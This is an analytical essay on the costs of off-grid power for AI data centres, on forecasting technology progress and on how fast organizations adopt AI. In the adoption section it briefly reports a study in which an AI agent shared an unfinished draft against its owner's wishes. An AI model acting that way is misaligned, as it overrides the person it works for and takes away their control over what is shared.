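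More recent estimates are less favourable, though none is for the same design. For a 627-megawatt site in West Texas, S&P Global (2026) put solar with batteries at $130 per megawatt-hour before tax credits and combined-cycle gas at $61. The totals over 20 years were $6.2 billion and $2.9 billion, or about $9,900 and $4,600 per kilowatt. Newkirk and colleagues estimated $330 per megawatt-hour for a West Texas site that runs on solar and batteries alone 99% of the time. Their estimate fell to $270 if direct current went straight from the panels to the chips, but some of the safety equipment for that design isn't yet on sale.

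Cloudy spells account for much of the cost of going without gas. Newkirk and colleagues compared sites in Colorado and northern California that get about the same sunlight over a year. Power cost $210 per megawatt-hour in Colorado and $610 in California, because the California site needed far more panels and batteries to get through its worst five days, which were much darker. A few gas generators could cover those days much more cheaply, which is the main attraction of the 2024 design.

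Newkirk and colleagues also calculated a cost that includes the delay:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of the power system + value of computing lost while waiting) / energy delivered

In the model, an hour of one chip's time is worth $2.40, its rental price, and solar takes two years to build. Under these assumptions, solar with direct current is the cheapest option in 85% of American locations, or about 55% if gas takes three years instead of about four. The only gas plants in the model are turbines, so the result shows that solar can cost less than gas plants that are slow to build. It doesn't compare solar with gas engines, which developers are increasingly ordering and which can arrive in 15 to 24 months.

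Few companies have tried it. Since June 2025 Crusoe and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, have run a small data centre in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the data centre had power 99.2% of the time over seven months.

### Quick delivery and falling costs

Developers choose small units because they can get them sooner and switch them on in stages. Both advantages hold even if the units don't get cheaper as companies build more of them, and the units' cost records vary widely.

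Solar modules and lithium-ion batteries for electronics have learning rates above 20%, compared with 4% for combined-cycle gas plants in Healey's data, which fits the prediction that technologies with smaller units improve faster.

Bloom's fuel cell generator is about a hundredth the size of an aeroderivative turbine, but on Sweerts and colleagues' trend line that difference adds only three percentage points to the expected learning rate. At a learning rate of 14%, the average for the storage technologies they studied, including fuel cells, cumulative production would have to double a little over four times, to about 18 times today's total, to lower the price from $3,500 per kilowatt to a turbine's $1,850.

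Piston engines are also small, but manufacturers have made them for more than a century. Even very large orders from data centres add little to their cumulative production, so their cost would fall slowly even with a good learning rate. Pandey and colleagues found that prices are currently rising for every type of generator, because demand exceeds supply.

### A one-gigawatt site

Suppose a site needs 1,000 megawatts and has no grid connection. Each machine is out of service 5% of the time, for repairs or maintenance, and failures are independent. The owner wants full power 99% of the time. (Newkirk and colleagues found that raising reliability to 99.9% wasn't worth the cost anywhere they looked.) The number of machines needed depends on their size:

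| Size of each machine | Needed to carry the load | Needed with spares | Total capacity | Spare capacity relative to load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 3 | 5 | 2,000 MW | 100% |
| 34 MW | 30 | 35 | 1,190 MW | 19% |
| 4.5 MW | 223 | 244 | 1,098 MW | 10% |

Four large turbines would supply full power only 98.6% of the time, so the owner needs a fifth. Of 244 small engines, about 12 are out of service on average, and rarely more than 21. The 10% margin is close to what is used in practice, since Pandey and colleagues estimate that a large engine-powered campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 10% to 17% extra capacity to cover failures. The large turbines would have to cost 45% less per kilowatt than the engines to match their total cost.

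This overstates the advantage. An owner of large turbines could use small engines or a grid connection as backup instead of two idle turbines. Some failures also aren't independent. A broken gas pipeline would stop all 244 engines, just as it would stop all five turbines.

Starting in stages also brings in revenue earlier. Suppose both plants reach full power in month 36, but the large plant starts all at once while the engines come online in blocks of 100 megawatts, one a month from month 27. The engines would supply 375 megawatt-years of power before month 36. At $11 million per megawatt-year, that would earn $4.1 billion in revenue, provided the buildings and chips are ready.

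But large turbines can also start in stages. If the first began running in month 30 and the second in month 33, the engines' lead would shrink to about $0.8 billion, though the large plant would have no spare turbine during those months. Earlier delivery matters more, because getting the engines a year sooner would add another $11 billion in revenue. The current gap in delivery times can be longer than a year.

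### Limits of small units

Hundreds of machines need a lot of maintenance. If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the gigawatt site above requires nearly 1,000 services a year, or about 19 a week.

Air permits usually depend on a plant's total emissions, so dividing the plant into small units doesn't help much. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour reaches the 250-ton federal threshold at about 259 megawatts, whatever the size of its units.

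Fuel can also fall short. The permit application for the planned Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas is for 5,230 megawatts of generators, but one supplier's contract covers only enough gas for about 750. Solar panels need no fuel, but they need land. If panels produce a quarter of their peak output on average, a gigawatt of steady power takes at least 4 gigawatts of panels. At the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues assume, 4 gigawatts of panels would cover about 26 square miles.

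Off-grid plants also have to keep their own power steady. At Colossus 1, the chips' demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out turbine shafts, so xAI added 150 megawatts of batteries. In a short circuit, however, batteries, solar panels and fuel cells supply only 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, compared with 5 to 10 times for engines and turbines, so ordinary circuit breakers may not detect the fault. Owners can fix this by adding rotating machines, but that makes the plant more expensive.

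The factories can also become the bottleneck. Four companies make most Western turbine blades, which need rare alloys and very precise machining, and the same companies supply jet-engine makers. Bloom made about 1 gigawatt of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and aimed to reach 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. Even at that rate, Project Jupiter alone would take more than a year of Bloom's output.

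Engines need far less of these alloys, and their makers are expanding faster. INNIO, which makes the engines for the Shackelford County campus, plans to raise its output from 3.5 gigawatts in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. When large turbines sold out, buyers could turn to companies that had mostly made engines for ships or trucks.

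### Plans and operating plants

Far more on-site power is planned than running. In mid-2026 Thomas counted 59 American data centres that planned to generate their own power, more than a quarter of all planned capacity in the country:

| Status of the generators | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Announced only | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 32.5 GW |
| Under construction | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 2.0 GW |

Three-quarters of the operating capacity was at xAI's two Memphis sites. Thomas also lists about 7.8 gigawatts at projects under construction, including sites where builders have started the data centre but not yet its power plant. Worldwide, BloombergNEF found 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating at data centres and about 114 gigawatts planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

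Firm orders are a better sign of intent than announcements or permits. One 560-megawatt project in Texas got its air permit in less than a month for a $900 fee, and applicants don't need a tenant, financing or a gas supply to get such a permit. In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders, including about 20 gigawatts ordered between April and June. But some buyers have no site for their equipment and hope to resell it at a profit.

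Thomas expects about 3 gigawatts of generators to be running by the end of 2026. Holbrook and colleagues also expect about 3 gigawatts by then, but they count the computing that the generators supply. For the end of 2027, Thomas's estimates range from 5 gigawatts if permits and construction run late to 13 if every project with a signed tenant opens on time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

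## Whether "digital versus physical" is the right division

Forecasters who expect AI to follow computing because it is digital assume that digital technologies improve quickly and predictably while physical ones improve slowly. The best support for this view comes from studies of old forecasts.

### How old forecasts turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale. The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and 50% or less in the other eight fields, which included transport,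 health, materials and aerospace.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list, so they were slightly overconfident about computing and very overconfident about everything else.

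Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from books and reports of the 1990s and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A forecast counted as true if a system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The grades measure whether a technology existed, not how cheap or common it was.

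Another study gives the split less support. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Technology area was one of the nine, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Fye and colleagues did find that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data.

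The successful categories in these studies include satellites, sensors and robots, which are physical objects. The results therefore support a divide between information technology and everything else more than one between software and hardware.

A good forecasting record may also reflect fast progress more than predictability. The economist John Kay argues that anyone who extrapolated the 1966 pace of change would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. If forecasters are equally optimistic about every field, the fastest-moving field will have the best record even if nobody understands it better than the others.

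These studies also graded only what forecasters had predicted, so they missed technologies that took everyone by surprise. AI recently produced a large surprise. Mollick (2026) reports in *The Organizational AI Gap* that in autumn 2026 betting markets still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in about 2035. A mathematician working with an Anthropic model proved it a few weeks later, about nine years earlier than the markets had forecast.

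Albright attributes the good forecasts about computing to trends already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily getting better and cheaper, and lower costs let more people experiment with them, which kept the trend going. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) offers some support for relying on trends. Among 423 forecasts on subjects from energy to population, those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Solar panels also have a long, steady trend, so if that is what makes a technology predictable, they should be predictable too.

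### Copying and revision

Software does have two unusual advantages. First, copying software, such as an AI model, costs almost nothing, so the average cost per copy roughly halves each time the number of copies doubles. On a graph this looks like a learning rate of 50%, even if the programmers haven't become any better at making the software. Second, a company can update every copy of a program overnight, whereas the owner of a solar panel keeps the same design for decades.

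Both advantages depend on having many users of the same program. A government that orders a payroll system for one department pays the whole cost of writing it, with no other buyers to share that cost. This may be one reason why IT projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data go over budget by an average of 73%, compared with 36% for tunnels and 26% for bridges.

Solar cells, lithium-ion batteries and LED lamps are physical, but all three became much cheaper as factories made huge numbers of nearly identical units. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) found in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* that solar power also gained from progress in semiconductors and electronics. Some of the advances that made computers cheaper therefore helped a physical technology too.

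### Six sorting rules compared

Forecasters could instead sort technologies by unit size, design complexity, customization, the share of work done on site, or the time it takes to test a change. The table shows whether each rule predicts fast, middling or slow improvement for ten technologies:

| Technology | Digital or physical | Unit size | Design complexity | Customization | Work on site | Speed of iteration |
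|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Batteries for electronics | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Wind turbines | Slow | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Nuclear plants | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Home energy retrofits | Slow | Fast | Middle | Slow | Slow | Fast |
| Custom IT systems | Fast | Middle | Slow | Slow | Fast | Middle |
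| AI chips | Unclear | Fast | Middle | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Gigawatt training clusters | Unclear | Slow | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| AI models | Fast | Fast per copy, slow per training run | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Gas engines for on-site power | Slow | Middle | Middle | Fast | Middle | Middle |

The unit-size ratings for hardware use Sweerts and colleagues' cutoffs of 10 kilowatts and 100 megawatts. Malhotra and Schmidt supplied some of the complexity and customization ratings, including those for solar modules, wind turbines and nuclear plants. The remaining ratings are rough judgements, and an engineer could reasonably change several of them.

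Every rule predicts slow improvement for nuclear plants, and every rule except "digital or physical" predicts fast improvement for solar modules. So comparing solar with nuclear power, as writers on this subject often do, can't show which of the other five rules is best.

Home retrofits are a more informative case, because the jobs are small and quick but every house is different. If retrofitting stayed expensive after millions of jobs, that would be evidence against sorting technologies by unit size or speed of iteration alone.

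AI models are a problem for the complexity rule. Changing how a developer trains a model can affect almost everything the model does, so its parts are tightly connected. McNerney and colleagues' theory would predict slow improvement, yet models have improved very quickly. One likely reason is that developers can retrain the whole model instead of redesigning its parts by hand, and can first test ideas on small versions with less computing power.

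The forecast for a training cluster depends heavily on which rule is used to classify it. A forecaster who classes the cluster as digital would expect fast improvement, while one who classes it by the size of the whole site would expect slow improvement. The other four rules give forecasts in between, because factories make many of the parts but crews still have to connect and test them on site.

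In these cases, customization and iteration speed together look more useful than any single rule. Faster iteration lets engineers learn more often, and less customization lets them reuse more of what they learn. When customization is hard to judge, the amount of work done on site is a helpful substitute, because builders usually record their crews' hours. But ten examples, some chosen because their history is well known, can't establish which rule predicts best.

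### Hardware and soft costs in solar power

Sorting whole products as digital or physical also hides differences between their parts. *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) separates improvements in solar hardware from those in "soft technology", practices such as system design, permitting and supply management. Installed solar systems have become more than 99% cheaper since 1980, but soft technology accounts for only 10% to 15% of the fall, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*.

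Countries share improvements in hardware because they buy solar panels and other components on a world market, but they share improvements in soft technology much less. The costs of designing and installing a solar system, known as soft costs, are about 50% lower in Germany than in the United States. Countries that had better soft technology 20 years ago still do today.

Soft technology consists mostly of information and procedures, yet it improved more slowly than the hardware, which is nearly the reverse of what we would expect from the digital–physical split. Jessika Trancik, the study's senior author, notes that much information processing still happens through people talking to one another. A permit office that answers questions by phone, for example, doesn't benefit from how easily digital information can be copied.

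The parts that improve slowly also make up more of the total cost as the fast-improving ones get cheaper. In a typical home solar system, everything except the panels accounted for 58% of the cost in 2007 and 77% in 2015, according to research cited in PV Tech's *Solving the soft-cost puzzle*. These shares imply that panels became about 59% cheaper relative to the rest of the system.

Improving one part can still make another cheaper. The efficiency of solar modules doubled between 1980 and 2017, which lowered the cost of a whole system by 17%. About 40% of that saving came from lower soft costs, probably because installers needed fewer panels for the same output. Klemun and colleagues therefore traced how each feature of the technology affected each cost, instead of only adding up separate trends for hardware and labour.

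### Forecasting part by part

A forecaster can apply the same idea to AI by dividing the cost of computing into parts and giving each its own rate of decline:

total cost after t years = A × (1 − a)^t + B × (1 − b)^t + C × (1 − c)^t

*A*, *B* and *C* are the starting costs of the parts, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares by which they fall each year. Suppose computing costs $100 at first, of which chips account for $60, power and cooling for $30, and everything else for $10. Chips get 30% cheaper each year for the same amount of computing. In one scenario nothing else changes. In the other, the energy needed for each calculation also falls by 20% a year, and the cost of power and cooling falls with it:

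| Part | Cost now | After five years if only chips get cheaper | After five years if energy use also falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $60 | $10 | $10 |
| Power and cooling | $30 | $30 | $10 |
| Everything else | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $100 | $50 | $30 |
| Average yearly fall | | 13% | 21% |

When only chips improve, the total cost halves in five years, and the unchanged parts' share of it rises from 40% to 80%. The annual decline also slows, from 18% in the first year to only 8% in the fifth. A forecaster who projected the first year's rate for a decade would expect the total to fall by 86%, but it would fall by 58%.

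Lower energy use changes the result because a data centre then needs less electricity, cooling and power equipment for the same work, much as efficient solar modules need less labour to install. An assumption of 20% a year is fairly cautious, since Epoch AI's figures for the largest data centres imply that energy per calculation has recently fallen by about 30% a year. But power could also become more expensive. If its cost rose by 5% a year and chips used as much energy as before, the total would fall only to $58.

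A forecaster who splits a training cluster into parts doesn't have to decide whether the whole is digital or physical. They can compare the chips with other mass-produced electronics and the buildings with other construction projects. But each extra part needs its own estimate, which may be little better than a guess. Splitting a product is worthwhile mainly when the parts are large and likely to improve at different rates.

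### How fast organizations can adopt AI

Cheap computing doesn't guarantee fast adoption. In Greene and colleagues' data, digital technologies spread no faster than energy supply technologies, and lower unit prices didn't speed up adoption by firms. Staff may need years to change how they work, even if their company can copy an AI model in minutes.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, using AI to cut discovery to one year shortens the total by only 25%, from twelve years to nine.

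Software companies provide some early evidence. Narayanan says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many of them, but that they release products only moderately faster and the benefits to users remain unclear. Writing code is only one step in making useful software, and people still do many of the others.

People who expect faster change reply that AI can take over those steps too. *AI is not a normal technology*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), argues that the dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. If it can, AI could do much of the adapting itself by rewriting procedures, training staff and checking other AIs' work. New companies could also start with AI doing most jobs, so slow organizations would lose business to them instead of slowing everyone else down.

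Mollick's conversations with executives support both sides. The executives say that a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive in a year, finishing projects that had occupied dozens of people for months. These figures are impressions rather than measurements, but even a much smaller gain would show that some groups can adapt quickly. The executives also describe infighting and confusion as the rest of the company tries to keep up.

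AI still has trouble with the social side of work. Mollick describes a Google study that placed an AI agent on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent got a lot done, but it also shared an unfinished draft against its owner's wishes and bothered senior staff with minor problems. An AI that reorganized a company would need to be much better at judging whom to ask and what to share.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents doing open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If that gap persists, organizations will probably remain a bottleneck. Narayanan (2026) accepts in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this view could stop being true after a sudden jump in AI progress, such as one caused by AI systems that build better AI systems.

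Even very capable AI would not remove every delay. Doctors may have to follow patients for years to see whether a drug is safe, and governments decide what evidence to require. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether computer simulations and regulatory reform could shorten such tests. If reforms halved the length of the trials in the earlier example, the drug would take five years instead of nine, which would save more time than AI did by speeding up discovery.

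The two views lead to different predictions about new companies. If organizational habits are the main obstacle, companies built around AI should quickly overtake established ones in businesses such as software and marketing, which need few permits or buildings. They should gain ground much more slowly in medicine and construction, where new companies face many of the same outside delays as established ones. Rapid gains in those fields too would be strong evidence that AI can shorten the outside delays.
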